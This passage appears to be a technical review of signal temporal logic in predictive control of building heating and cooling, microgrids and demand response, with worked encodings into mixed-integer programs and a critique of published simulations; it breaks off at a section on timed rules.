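# Signal temporal logic in the control of buildings, microgrids and demand response

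## The control problems and the two ways of stating requirements

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on measured quantities over specified periods of time. For example, it can express the requirement that a room that gets too warm must cool down within 30 minutes. Maler and Nickovic introduced STL in 2004 to check whether recorded or simulated signals met such requirements. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2014) extended its use from checking to control in *Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. In their method, an engineer writes the requirement in STL, software translates it into constraints, and an optimizing controller searches for the cheapest way to satisfy them. They tested the method in simulation on a building's heating and ventilation.

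Optimizing controllers for buildings and power systems were in use before signal temporal logic, and engineers have always been able to write the constraints by hand. Stating the requirements in logic and then translating them into constraints leads to the same kind of optimization problem. The open question is whether this extra step has any practical benefit.

### What the controllers decide

A building climate controller decides how much heating or cooling to supply, and when. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) simulates a house where the controller sets the speed of a heat pump's compressor every 15 minutes. The controller is meant to use little electricity while keeping the indoor temperature inside a comfort band, the range of temperatures that counts as acceptable. The band is narrower when the family is at home. Other controllers choose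 only the temperature set-point and leave the equipment to its own thermostat. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2024) describes one that chose the set-point once an hour in an occupied house in Indiana. Air, walls and floors store heat, so a decision made now still matters hours later.

A microgrid is a local network of generators, storage and loads that can run connected to the main grid or "islanded" from it (Muszynski 2025, *EnergyTwin*). Engineers usually split its control into layers by speed. According to *Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating* (2025), the fastest layer keeps voltage and frequency stable over milliseconds to seconds. A second layer removes the remaining error over seconds to minutes. The slowest layer schedules battery charging, generator use and power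 purchases over minutes to hours. *A multilayer, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control* (2020) describes a similar hierarchy for the main grid, with steps of seconds, minutes and quarter-hours. Operators of large grids also monitor the area control error (ACE), which measures a region's imbalance by adding its weighted frequency error to its unscheduled exchange of power with its neighbours.

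Demand response means changing electricity use in response to prices, grid signals or available renewable power. The operator decides which loads to move, how far and for how long. New Energy World's *AI enables data centre demand flexibility in UK-first trial* (2026) describes a live trial at a London data centre. Heat pumps, electric cars and batteries are more common candidates, and the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* cites studies in which small adjustments to such devices yield as much flexibility as several large power plants. In a heated building, the heat pump can pause for as long as the temperature stays within the comfort band.

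### A one-room model

How long that is depends on two properties of the building. One is its thermal resistance R, which measures how well it keeps heat in. The other is its thermal capacitance C, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. If time runs in steps of length Δt, the temperature T at the next step is

T(k+1) = a·T(k) + (1 − a)·(θ(k) + R·(Q(k) + w(k))), with a = exp(−Δt/(R·C)).

Here Q is the heat from the heating system and w is the heat from sunshine, people and appliances. The effective surrounding temperature θ is a weighted average of the temperatures of the outdoor air and the deep interior of the walls and floors. The number a is the share of the present temperature that carries over to the next step.

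Pergantis and colleagues fitted this equation to their Indiana house and found a = 0.8 for one-hour steps, R = 0.7 °C per kilowatt and C ≈ 6.5 kilowatt-hours per °C. Their figures give θ of roughly 12 °C when it is −5 °C outside. With θ = 12 °C and w = 0, an unheated house at 20 °C falls to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 12 = 18.4 °C after an hour. Each kilowatt of heating over that hour adds 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 °C.

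The model is crude but predicts well enough to be useful. Its one-hour predictions in Indiana had a typical error of 0.41 °C on data not used for fitting, and *On the round-trip efficiency of an HVAC-based virtual battery* (2018) cites an argument that a model of this order is adequate for up to a few days. Larger buildings need more equations of the same form, one for each room and wall.

### One cycle of model predictive control

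Model predictive control (MPC) uses such a model to plan ahead. At each step the controller measures the current state, collects forecasts, and computes the best plan over a future period called the horizon. It carries out only the first step of the plan, then repeats the process.

Suppose the house above is at 18 °C and its occupants return in three hours. The house must stay at or above 17 °C until then and be at 20 °C when they return. The heating can deliver up to 20 kW and the electricity price is flat, so the best plan uses the least heat. With the model's numbers, that plan is 1.4 kW in the first hour, 17.9 kW in the second and the full 20 kW in the third, which brings the house to 17.0, 18.5 and 20.0 °C at the end of each hour. Heating late is cheapest because heat supplied early leaks away before the occupants return.

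The controller now supplies 1.4 kW for an hour. If the wind picks up during that hour, the thermometer might read 16.8 °C at the end of it instead of the planned 17.0 °C. The controller then solves the problem again from 16.8 °C and raises the next hour's heating from 17.9 to 19.0 kW, so the house should still reach 20 °C on time. The method is attractive because the controller can use each new measurement to correct earlier errors.

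They correct them late, however, and the house spent some time 0.2 °C below its limit. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) lists model errors, weather forecast errors and equipment limits as reasons why temperatures leave the band in practice. A strict constraint is also a problem when the house is already too cold, because no plan can then satisfy it. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which permits a violation but adds a penalty for it to the cost. If the penalty is large enough, the optimizer violates the limit only when it has no alternative.

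MPC with directly written constraints already works in practice. In tests from January to March 2023, the Indiana controller, which planned 24 hours ahead and used no temporal logic, cut daily heating energy by an average of 19% (95% confidence interval 13–24%) while people lived in the house.

### Linear and mixed-integer programs

The three-hour plan is the solution of a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of the unknowns subject to limits on other such sums. Computers reliably solve even large linear programs because the time needed grows only polynomially with their size. Some related problems are just as manageable. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026), for example, uses a cost with squared terms and still obtains a convex problem, in which any local optimum is also global.

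A linear problem needs extra variables when it includes on/off choices. In the heat pump that Liebeskind and colleagues simulate, a fan and a pump draw 531 W whenever the compressor runs, at any speed. The cost therefore jumps when the machine switches on, and a weighted sum of compressor speeds cannot express that jump. A binary variable for each time step can, by taking the value 1 if the machine is on and 0 if it is off. A linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

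Their controller plans 24 hours in steps of 15 minutes, so it has 96 binary variables and 2^96 possible on/off patterns, about 8 × 10^28. Solvers avoid trying them all by proving that whole families of patterns cannot improve on a solution already found. This often works very well, but MILPs are NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance, and a controller that must act every few minutes cannot wait for a slow solve. Liebeskind and colleagues stop their solver once it is provably within 1% of the optimum, or after two seconds. Pergantis and colleagues avoided binary variables altogether by rewriting the power use of their heat pump and its backup heater as a convex function.

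Timed requirements also introduce choices. With a sample every ten minutes, "at most 24 °C at some point in the next 20 minutes" can be met at any of three samples. An engineer can write this by hand with a binary variable for each sample, which may equal 1 only if that sample is at most 24 °C, and a constraint that at least one of any three consecutive variables equals 1. Translation software for STL produces the same sort of constraints automatically.

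### Requirements in signal temporal logic

The smallest piece of an STL formula is a predicate, a condition on a signal at one moment, such as T ≤ 24 °C. Formulas combine predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written ⇒), and with three operators that refer to time:

- **Always**, □[a, b] φ: the condition φ holds at every moment from a to b time units from now.
- **Eventually**, ◇[a, b] φ: φ holds at one or more moments in that interval.
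- **Until**, φ U[a, b] ψ: ψ comes true at some moment in the interval, and φ holds from now up to that moment.

Two formulas come from the simulations of Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. In the first, H is the horizon:

□[0, H] (occupied ⇒ T > T_comfort)

The formula requires the room's temperature to be above the comfort temperature whenever the room is occupied between now and the end of the horizon. The controller in that simulation knows the occupancy schedule in advance, so an engineer could get the same effect from an ordinary lower limit that applies only in the occupied hours. Shi and Jones write their comfort band this way, as a pair of limits that change with the schedule.

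The second formula concerns the grid, for a region whose ACE should stay small:

□ (|ACE| ≥ 0.01 ⇒ ◇[0, τ] |ACE| < 0.01)

Whenever the magnitude of the area control error reaches 0.01 or more, it must fall below 0.01 again within τ seconds. Raman and colleagues used τ = 5 and τ = 10. A fixed limit on the error cannot express this requirement, which allows the error to cross the threshold and restricts only how long it stays there.

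A household fuse box supplies a case for "until". *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control* (2024), a field study in an occupied house, found from manufacturers' curves that a 100-ampere circuit breaker can carry up to 115 A for up to five minutes without tripping. The study did not use STL, but its finding goes into the language easily, with I for the current:

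□ (I > 100 A ⇒ (I ≤ 115 A) U[0, 5 min] (I ≤ 100 A))

In words, the formula requires that whenever the current exceeds 100 A, it stays at or below 115 A until it returns to 100 A or less, which it must do within five minutes. The formula is precise but slightly wrong. A current that stays at 114 A except for a momentary dip to 100 A every five minutes satisfies it, yet the breaker may well heat up enough to trip. An engineer writing constraints by hand could make the same mistake. Formal notation makes a requirement unambiguous but doesn't ensure that it is the right one.

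### The robustness margin

Besides true or false, STL assigns each trajectory a number called the robustness margin. It is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails, and its size indicates by how much. For the predicate T ≤ 24 °C, the margin is 24 − T. The operator "not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

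Suppose a room's temperature is sampled five times, ten minutes apart. A strict requirement is that the temperature never exceeds 24 °C. A lenient one is that whenever it exceeds 24 °C, it returns to 24 °C or below within 20 minutes. The strict formula covers all five samples, which span 40 minutes. The lenient one covers only the first three, because checking each sample requires the next 20 minutes of data.

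| Minute | Temperature (°C) | Margin of T ≤ 24 °C | Largest margin from now to 20 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 24.6 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 24.9 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 23.7 | 0.3 | |
| 40 | 23.0 | 1.0 | |

The strict requirement has the smallest entry of the third column as its margin, −0.9 °C, so the trace violates it. The lenient requirement has the smallest entry of the last column, +0.3 °C, so the same trace satisfies it with 0.3 °C to spare. (The words "whenever the room is above 24 °C" turn out to do no work in the calculation. The 20 minutes include the present moment, so a room that is already cool enough passes at once. The same holds for the ACE formula.)

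An optimizer can look for the plan with the largest margin, or accept a slightly negative margin when no plan satisfies the formula. But the margin depends only on the worst sample, so it would still be −0.9 °C if the room had stayed at 24.9 °C all afternoon. Building engineers often prefer to measure violations in Kelvin-hours, the depth of a violation multiplied by its duration. The trace above has a violation of (0.6 + 0.9) × 1/6 = 0.25 Kelvin-hours against the strict requirement, and a whole afternoon at 24.9 °C would have many times more. The better measure depends on whether the harm comes from the peak violation or from cumulative exposure.

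### What would count as a gain

Interest in these controllers now also comes from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, the specification states formally which effects are acceptable, and the verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. Electricity balancing was an early proposed use. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, names it as a possible first demonstration. The revised plan of May 2026 (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*) still lists it, though the programme's initial focus is now cybersecurity. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*,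 published by AI Frontiers, puts the cost of balancing the British grid at over £3 billion a year. A controller that combines a thermal model with an STL formula already has modest versions of a world model and a specification, so it is a natural place to see how useful formal requirements are in practice.

Signal temporal logic could be useful in three ways. It might give better control, meaning lower cost or fewer violations than the same optimizer achieves with constraints written by hand. It might give stronger assurance that the requirement will hold. Or it might save engineering work when people write, check or change requirements.

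Claims of better control need a fair comparison, which is easy to get wrong. In the simulations of Liebeskind and colleagues, three control algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use at the largest penalty weight, while the choice between soft and hard comfort limits changed energy use by 7 to 33%. If an STL controller outperforms one with a different penalty, the penalty may therefore be the reason. Reported savings also vary with the baseline and the scope of the trial. Pergantis and colleagues reviewed field trials of home heating and cooling and found average savings of 15% where researchers controlled a whole building and compared it with a measured baseline, 26% where the baseline was simulated, and 36% where the trial covered only single rooms.

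Part of the original argument for the method was that it saves work. In 2014, Raman and colleagues called translating requirements into constraints by hand "cumbersome and problem-specific". That is plausible for a formula with several nested time limits, but much less so for the occupied-room formula, which takes one line by hand. Their 2017 experiments compared the times of two automatic translations, but did not compare either with an engineer's manual translation.

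## From a timed requirement to constraints an optimizer can solve

The translation that Raman and colleagues automated is easiest to follow on a single requirement. Take a room with a limit of 24 °C on a hot afternoon. The room may exceed the limit for a while, but it must return to 24 °C or below within 30 minutes, and it must never exceed 26 °C. The controller plans in 15-minute steps, numbered k = 0 to 7, so the plan reaches 105 minutes ahead. In STL the requirement is

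□[0, 75 min] ◇[0, 30 min] (T ≤ 24) and □[0, 105 min] (T ≤ 26)

The first "always" stops at 75 minutes because a check at that moment needs temperatures up to minute 105. The bound of the formula is the sum of its nested upper time limits, here 75 + 30 = 105 minutes. A plan must be at least that long to determine whether the formula holds.

### The Boolean encoding

The method gives each part of the formula its own variable at each step, equal to 1 if that part holds there and 0 if it fails. It begins with the predicates. For T ≤ 24 at step k it creates a binary variable z_k and ties it to the temperature with two linear constraints, or rows:

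24 − T_k ≤ M·z_k − ε

T_k − 24 ≤ M·(1 − z_k) − ε

Here M is a number larger than any difference that can occur, and ε is a very small one. If z_k = 1, the second row forces the temperature below 24 °C, and the first row is too loose to have any effect. If z_k = 0, the first row forces the temperature above 24 °C, and the second has no effect. The ε keeps the temperature from being exactly 24 °C.

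Larger parts of the formula get their values from smaller ones by fixed rules:

| Part of the formula | Rows for its variable z |
|---|---|
| not A | z = 1 − z_A |
| A₁ and … and A_m | z ≤ z_i for every i; z ≥ 1 − m + (z₁ + … + z_m) |
| A₁ or … or A_m | z ≥ z_i for every i; z ≤ z₁ + … + z_m |
| always A, over an interval | the "and" rule, applied to A at every step of the interval |
| eventually A, over an interval | the "or" rule, applied to A at every step of the interval |

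If an "and" has three parts and only two hold, the rows give z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, so z is 0. If all three hold, the last row gives z ≥ 1. Because the rows force z to be 0 or 1, z can be a continuous variable. Only the predicates need binary variables, one for each predicate at each step.

"A until B" holds at a step if B holds there, or if A holds there and "A until B" holds at the next step. At the last step, it holds exactly when B does. The software encodes this rule at each step with "and" and "or" rows, and adds separate "always" and "eventually" rows to enforce the time limits.

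A final constraint sets the whole formula's variable at step 0 to 1. The solver then looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies all these constraints and the thermal model.

Similar rules already existed for encoding linear temporal logic, an older language that measures time in steps instead of minutes. Raman and colleagues point out that STL is formally equivalent to it in sampled time. An STL requirement is written in minutes, however, so it does not depend on the step length. If the controller moves to 5-minute steps, the formula stays the same and the software generates 22 binary variables instead of eight.

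### The same rows by hand

For the room, the software creates six "eventually" variables, one for each of the steps 0 to 5, and one "always" variable that covers all six. The final constraint sets the "always" variable to 1. By the "and" rule, each "eventually" variable must then be 1 as well, and by the "or" rule this means that at least one of three consecutive z's is 1:

z_k + z_(k+1) + z_(k+2) ≥ 1, for k = 0 to 5

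The predicate rows also simplify. The row that forces z_k to be 1 in a cool room is unnecessary, because a plan never gains anything here from a z_k that is 0. In the remaining row, the cap of 26 °C supplies a natural value for M, namely 2 (and ε can go, since a temperature of exactly 24 °C is acceptable):

T_k ≤ 24 + 2·(1 − z_k), for k = 0 to 7

This row is the 24 °C limit when z_k = 1 and the 26 °C cap when z_k = 0. The whole requirement then takes 14 rows and eight binary variables. The general rules, applied literally, produce 48 rows for the 30-minute part alone, with the same eight binary variables. The two versions allow the same temperatures, except for the tiny margin that ε removes.

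An engineer who knows integer programming could write the 14 rows by hand in a few minutes without having heard of temporal logic. Doing so also avoids a possible error in the general encoding, which uses the same M in both predicate rows. Setting M = 2 there would forbid temperatures below 22 °C, because the first row would become T_k ≥ 22 + ε whenever z_k = 1. Whoever writes the translation software must therefore choose an M that works for both rows.

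Automation is more useful when requirements are deeply nested or change often. Even then, a short loop with the step length as a parameter would handle switching to 5-minute steps in this example.

### Formulas that need no binary variables

Part of the requirement needs no binary variables. "Always at most 26 °C" becomes the eight linear constraints T_k ≤ 26. More generally, Raman and colleagues prove in their 2017 article that a convex control problem stays convex when the added formula contains only linear predicates or their negations, joined by "and" and "always". With a linear model and a linear cost, the result is a linear program.

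A linear predicate at one time step confines the plan to one side of a flat boundary, which is a convex set. "And" takes the intersection of such sets, which is also convex. "Always" is an "and" over time, so it preserves convexity too.

An "eventually" requirement can make the set of acceptable plans nonconvex. For example, if at least one of two temperature samples must be at most 24 °C, the pairs (24, 26) and (26, 24) both qualify, but their average, (25, 25), does not. Binary variables let the optimizer choose which sample must meet the limit.

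Any formula the theorem covers amounts to a list of ordinary limits, one per predicate and step, which an engineer would write without the logic. The occupied-room formula from the previous section is in effect such a formula, because a known schedule removes its "if … then". Raman and colleagues nevertheless used a mixed-integer encoding for it in their building simulation.

### A loophole and its repair

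The 14 rows enforce the formula correctly, but the formula is weaker than the sentence it came from. "Eventually" asks for one cool sample in every three, and the other two may be as hot as the cap allows. The first plan in this table satisfies every row:

| Step k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return only (°C) | 26 | 26 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| z_k | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
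| Return and stay (°C) | 26 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 24 |
| z_k | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The room is above its limit two-thirds of the time and averages about 25.3 °C if the pattern continues. Minimizing the cost of cooling favors this pattern, but how far the optimizer can exploit it depends on the building. The Indiana house from the previous section would need more than 50 kW of cooling to drop from 26 to 24 °C in a quarter of an hour, and 10 kW would shift its temperature by only about 0.4 °C in that time. The loophole therefore gains only a few tenths of a degree in that house, though it could gain much more in a room with little thermal mass and a strong supply of cold air.

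The mistake is easy to make, partly because the same term is used for different requirements. *DeepSTL* (2021), on translating English requirements into STL, illustrates "bounded stabilization" with the rule that an output must be below 2 at some point in the next 10 time units. A single brief dip satisfies this rule. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for a stricter rule, in which the signal must enter a band within 10 time units and then stay there for 8.

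The comfort rule needs the stricter form. Whenever the room is above 24 °C, it must return within 30 minutes and then stay at or below 24 °C for another 30:

□ (T > 24 ⇒ ◇[0, 30 min] □[0, 30 min] (T ≤ 24))

The second plan in the table follows this rule. If its pattern continues, the room is hot for two steps in every five and averages 24.8 °C. A longer cool stretch would lower both figures. The condition "T > 24 ⇒" had no effect in the simpler rule, but without it this formula would reject the plan. The room is cool at step 3, and no cool stretch of three samples begins at step 3, 4 or 5.

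By hand, the repair takes two more rows for each of the steps k = 1 to 5:

z_(k+1) ≥ z_k − z_(k−1) and z_(k+2) ≥ z_k − z_(k−1)

If the room turns cool at step k, the right-hand side is 1, so the room must stay cool for the next two steps. Otherwise the constraints have no effect. The first plan fails at k = 2, because z_3 would have to be 1.

Power engineers have long used constraints of this form. Once a large thermal generator starts up, it must usually run for a minimum number of hours. Elgersma, Aardal and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Formulations for Unit Commitment with Different Levels of Details*, write this rule as a sum over a sliding window. The number of start-ups in the last few hours can be at most 1 if the generator is running now, and must be 0 if it is not. If s_k is 1 when the room turns cool at step k and 0 otherwise, the same rule for the room is s_(k−2) + s_(k−1) + s_k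 ≤ z_k.

The comfort rule also limits how long each hot period can last, and this limit has a standard treatment too. *Tight MIP Formulations for Bounded Length Cyclic Sequences* (Kalinowski, Lidén and Waterer, 2018) gives integer-programming constraints for the minimum and maximum lengths of both "on" and "off" periods, motivated by railway maintenance scheduling. "Hot for at most two steps, then cool for at least three" is an instance of this problem.

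So this requirement can be expressed without the logic, but the logic makes it easier to read. The repaired formula shows both time limits on one line, whereas a reader has to work out what the hand-written rows mean. That might well help people catch mistakes, though the loophole shows that mistakes can go unnoticed in a one-line formula too.

### Carrying the past forward

Because model predictive control replans repeatedly, it can miss a deadline even though every plan satisfies the formula. Suppose the room is at 25 °C at 2:00, and the cheapest plan is to leave it warm for now and cool it to 24 °C by 2:30. The controller carries out only the first step, then plans again at 2:15. If it treats the requirement as new, the deadline moves to 2:45, and it can keep putting off the cooling this way all afternoon.

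The remedy is to keep the recent past in the problem. When the controller plans again at 2:15, it still includes the row for the window that began at 2:00:

z(2:00) + z(2:15) + z(2:30) ≥ 1

The room was hot at 2:00 and is still hot at 2:15, so the first two values are fixed at 0. The deadline does not change, so the new plan must make the third value equal to 1.

Raman and colleagues generalize this into an algorithm for requirements of the form "always φ", where φ has a bound of H steps. Each round covers a window of 2H steps. The control inputs in the first H steps have already been applied and are fixed, and the optimizer chooses the inputs for the other H. It must satisfy φ at every step from the start of the window up to the present. For "return within 30 minutes", H is 2 and the window has four steps. For "return and stay", the limits add up to an hour, so H is 4 and the window has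 eight steps. At start-up there are no past inputs, so the stored history grows by one step per round until it holds H steps.

They then prove that if the optimizer finds a solution in every round, the complete run satisfies "always φ". The theorem assumes exact forecasts and does not guarantee that a solution exists. If strong sunshine arrives just after the end of the planning horizon, the controller may let the room warm up and then be unable to cool it in time. A longer horizon reduces this risk but adds variables to the optimization.

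For the case without replanning, the 2017 article instead forces the last state of the plan to equal an earlier one, so that the plan can repeat forever. It uses one extra binary variable per step to choose where the loop closes. Forcing a loop can miss valid plans, because a system may satisfy a requirement forever without returning to exactly the same state.

Carrying information forward from past steps is probably the easiest part of the method for an engineer to forget, but it isn't hard to do by hand. The 30-minute rule requires storing one number to record whether the room was hot at the previous step.

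### The margin encoding and its cost

The Boolean encoding shows only whether the formula holds. A second encoding computes the robustness margin, so that the optimizer can maximize it or keep it at or above a set minimum. Each predicate gets a continuous variable equal to its margin, here r_k = 24 − T_k, and additional constraints enforce the "smallest of" and "largest of" rules for the operators.

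A linear program has no built-in "largest of", so the encoding uses binary variables as selectors. To make r the largest of r₁, …, r_m, it requires

r ≥ r_i and r ≤ r_i + M·(1 − p_i) for every i, with p₁ + … + p_m = 1

The first rows make r at least as large as every margin. Exactly one selector p_i equals 1, and for that i the second row makes r equal r_i. Both conditions can hold only if the selected margin is the largest. The smallest margin works the same way with the inequalities reversed. A survey, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), still presents nearly the same construction as the first approach to optimizing with STL. It gives the amount of computation required as the main drawback, since the number of binary variables grows as the formula becomes more complex, the time steps finer and the plan longer.

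The final constraint is now that the margin of the whole formula at step 0 is positive.

This encoding needs more binary variables than the Boolean one, because every "and" and "or" needs its own selectors. In the 30-minute rule, six "eventually" parts with three samples each need 18, and the "always" over the six needs another 6, for a total of 24 instead of 8.

Raman and colleagues timed both encodings on four formulas in 2014 and reprinted the measurements in 2017. The test involved no real or simulated building or grid, and the optimizer could set three signals directly to any values. Each plan had 30 steps of 0.025 seconds. The optimizer had to satisfy the formula with the smallest possible signals, and the margin encoding also had to achieve a margin of 0.1.

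| Requirement | Constraints: Boolean / margin | Time to build the problem (s) | Time to solve it (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signal 1 stays above 0.1 for 0.1 s | 154 / 488 | 1.71 / 2.04 | 0.0070 / 0.0085 |
| 2. As 1, and signal 2 stays below −0.5 | 364 / 897 | 1.94 / 2.69 | 0.0115 / 0.0229 |
| 3. For 0.5 s, signal 1 is never more than 0.1 s away from exceeding 0.1 | 244 / 1282 | 1.84 / 3.15 | 0.0064 / 0.1356 |
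| 4. Within 0.2 s signal 1 exceeds 0.1, and within 0.1 s of that moment signals 2 and 3 each do too | 574 / 1330 | 2.29 / 3.37 | 0.2167 / 238.6 |

For the first three formulas, both encodings solve in a fraction of a second, and most of the time is spent building the problem. This build time matters little in practice because a controller can build the structure once and reuse it in every round. For the third formula, which has the same shape as the 30-minute comfort rule, the margin encoding took about 21 times as long to solve as the other.

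On the fourth formula, the margin version took nearly four minutes against 0.22 seconds, about 1,100 times as long. It had only 2.3 times as many constraints, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The authors could not identify the cause, and noted that solvers for such problems rely on heuristics that are bound to fail on some instances. A four-minute delay would be tolerable for a room with 15-minute steps, but too long for the grid requirement of the previous section, which allows 5 or 10 seconds.

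Much of that time was avoidable. Tightening each predicate by 0.1 and using the Boolean encoding guarantees a fixed margin of 0.1. In the fourth formula, every "above 0.1" becomes "above 0.2". In the room, a margin of half a degree turns the 24 °C limit into 23.5 °C. This works because subtracting a constant from several margins lowers the largest and the smallest of them by that same constant. The test therefore shows how slow the margin encoding can be, but doesn't show that robust plans have to take long to compute.

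### Degrees and kilowatts

A margin in degrees is easy to interpret, but many building and grid requirements involve several quantities at once. Suppose a room must stay at or below 24 °C while its cooling system draws at most 10 kW. At 23.5 °C and 8 kW, the two margins are 0.5 °C and 2 kW. Joining the requirements with "and" gives the formula the smaller number, 0.5, as its margin, so an optimizer set to increase this margin will cool the room further.

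If an engineer now enters power in megawatts, the second margin and the formula's margin both become 0.002, and the optimizer will cut power and let the room warm up. The choice of units affects the size of the margin and the plan that maximizes it, but not the margin's sign, which determines whether the formula holds. Chalupa and colleagues note that a margin combining different physical units has no direct physical meaning, and that their logic inherits this limitation from STL.

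They suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) likewise scales all signals to lie between −1 and 1 before computing its own version of the margin. After scaling, the comparison no longer depends on the units, but it does depend on the ranges, which set how many kilowatts count as much as one degree. With ranges of 10 °C and 10 kW, the margins above become 0.05 and 0.2, and temperature is the tighter requirement. With a range of 2 °C for temperature, which is reasonable for an office, they become 0.25 and 0.2, and power is tighter.

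The same decision arises again when the controller softens a formula that it cannot satisfy. A permitted violation of 0.5 in the unscaled formula lets the room exceed its temperature limit by 0.5 °C and the cooling system exceed its power limit by 0.5 kW at the same time, even if the two violations are not equally serious. Conventional soft constraints need a comparable judgement, but the engineer makes it explicitly by setting a separate penalty for each limit.

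## Temperature control in occupied buildings

Raman and colleagues published their building simulation in 2014 and repeated it in 2017. The simulation is a good first test of what signal temporal logic adds, because its requirement is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The Bancroft Library simulation

The thermal model treats a building as an electrical circuit, with temperatures in place of voltages and heat flows in place of currents. Each room and each wall is a node with its own heat capacity, and thermal resistances connect neighboring nodes. For a room at temperature T, the equation is

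C·dT/dt = Σ (T_j − T)/R_j + ṁ·c·(T_s − T) + Q_sun + Q_int

The sum is the heat arriving from neighboring nodes. The next term is the heat from ventilation, where ṁ is the mass of air supplied per second, c is the specific heat of air and T_s is the temperature of the supplied air. Q_sun is the heat from sunlight through the window, and Q_int is the heat released inside the room. Walls follow a similar equation without the ventilation term.

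The researchers fitted the model to historical data, and Raman and colleagues show the fit for one thermal zone of the Bancroft Library at Berkeley. The supply air has a constant temperature, so the controller chooses only the air flow. The model multiplies the air flow by the room temperature, so it is nonlinear and has to be linearized before a MILP solver can use it.

Each plan covers 24 half-hour steps, or 12 hours. The stated aim is to minimize energy cost in dollars, but the printed objective is the total size of the air-flow commands and includes no price. The only comfort requirement is the formula from the first section, which requires the room's temperature to exceed the comfort value whenever the room is occupied. The formula sets no upper limit on temperature, so only the penalty on air flow keeps the controller from overheating the room.

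With the margin encoding, building the optimization problem took 4.1 seconds and solving it took 0.15 seconds. Both times are negligible next to a half-hour time step.

The result is a plot of room temperature, comfort limit, occupancy and air flow over one simulated day. Neither article reports energy use, cost or the size of any violation, and neither compares the controller with another. The controller never ran in the library itself. The simulation therefore shows that the method runs quickly on a small realistic model, but not whether it heats a building better than ordinary MPC.

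### Occupancy as a scheduled bound

Four steps are enough to show how a known schedule removes the "if … then" from this formula. The room is occupied during the middle two, and the comfort value is 20 °C:

| Step | Occupancy | Requirement in the formula | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | if 0 > 0, then T₀ > 20 | nothing |
| 1 | 1 | if 1 > 0, then T₁ > 20 | T₁ > 20 |
| 2 | 1 | if 1 > 0, then T₂ > 20 | T₂ > 20 |
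| 3 | 0 | if 0 > 0, then T₃ > 20 | nothing |

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so steps 0 and 3 add no constraints. "Always" requires the statements at steps 1 and 2 to both hold, so the temperature must be at least 20 °C at those two steps. This takes two linear constraints and no binary variables. Applied literally, the margin encoding would use 12 binary variables for the same four steps, with two selectors for each "if … then" and four for the "always".

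A controller with this limit will start heating before people arrive, since it would otherwise violate the limit at step 1. Conventional MPC also preheats, because this behaviour comes from the thermal model and the horizon. In Shi and Jones's simulations, for example, the scheduled band is 21–25 °C in occupied hours and 16–30 °C otherwise.

The printed formula also has two problems under the margin encoding, because it compares occupancy with a temperature difference in degrees. The margin of "if occupied, then T > 20" is the larger of −occupancy and T − 20. In an occupied room this is never below −1, so a room at 15 °C scores the same as one at 19 °C. If the controller softens the formula to accept a margin of −1, the temperature limit has no effect. In an empty cold room the margin is exactly 0, which fails if the margin must be strictly positive, although a solver's numerical tolerance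 would probably let it pass. Rescaling the occupancy signal fixes both problems, and using a scheduled bound avoids them.

The same reduction works for any condition that the controller knows beforehand and cannot influence. In the occupied Swiss house where Shi and Jones tested their method, the lower limit drops from 21.5 °C to 20.5 or 19.5 °C as sunshine gets stronger, a rule they adopted after feedback from the residents. Given a sunshine forecast, this rule becomes a limit that varies over time. An "if occupied" condition would need a binary variable if the controller could also decide which room hosts a meeting, because occupancy would then be part of the plan. Uncertain occupancy or weather is a different problem. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) addresses uncertain weather with much the same formula.

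The specification in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) also amounts to scheduled bounds. Five simulated rooms, connected in a ring, must stay between 16 and 24 °C for six hours, and between 18 and 22 °C from hour three to hour four. The formula contains only "always" and "and", so it belongs to the class that needs no binary variables. The equations have no heating term because the study measures tolerance rather than controlling the rooms. It finds that the rooms meet the formula as long as the outside temperature varies by no more than ±0.4017 °C, and illustrates this with 1,000 simulations using random variations in that range. Outdoor temperatures often change by several degrees in six hours, so the result is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to real buildings.

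### Rules with timers

Timed choices do arise in buildings when a rule depends on the controller's own actions, for example when it permits a limited excursion, as the 30-minute rule in the previous section does. *Signal Temporal Logic Control for Residential HVAC Systems to Accommodate High Solar* allows this kind of excursion so that homes can follow solar output.

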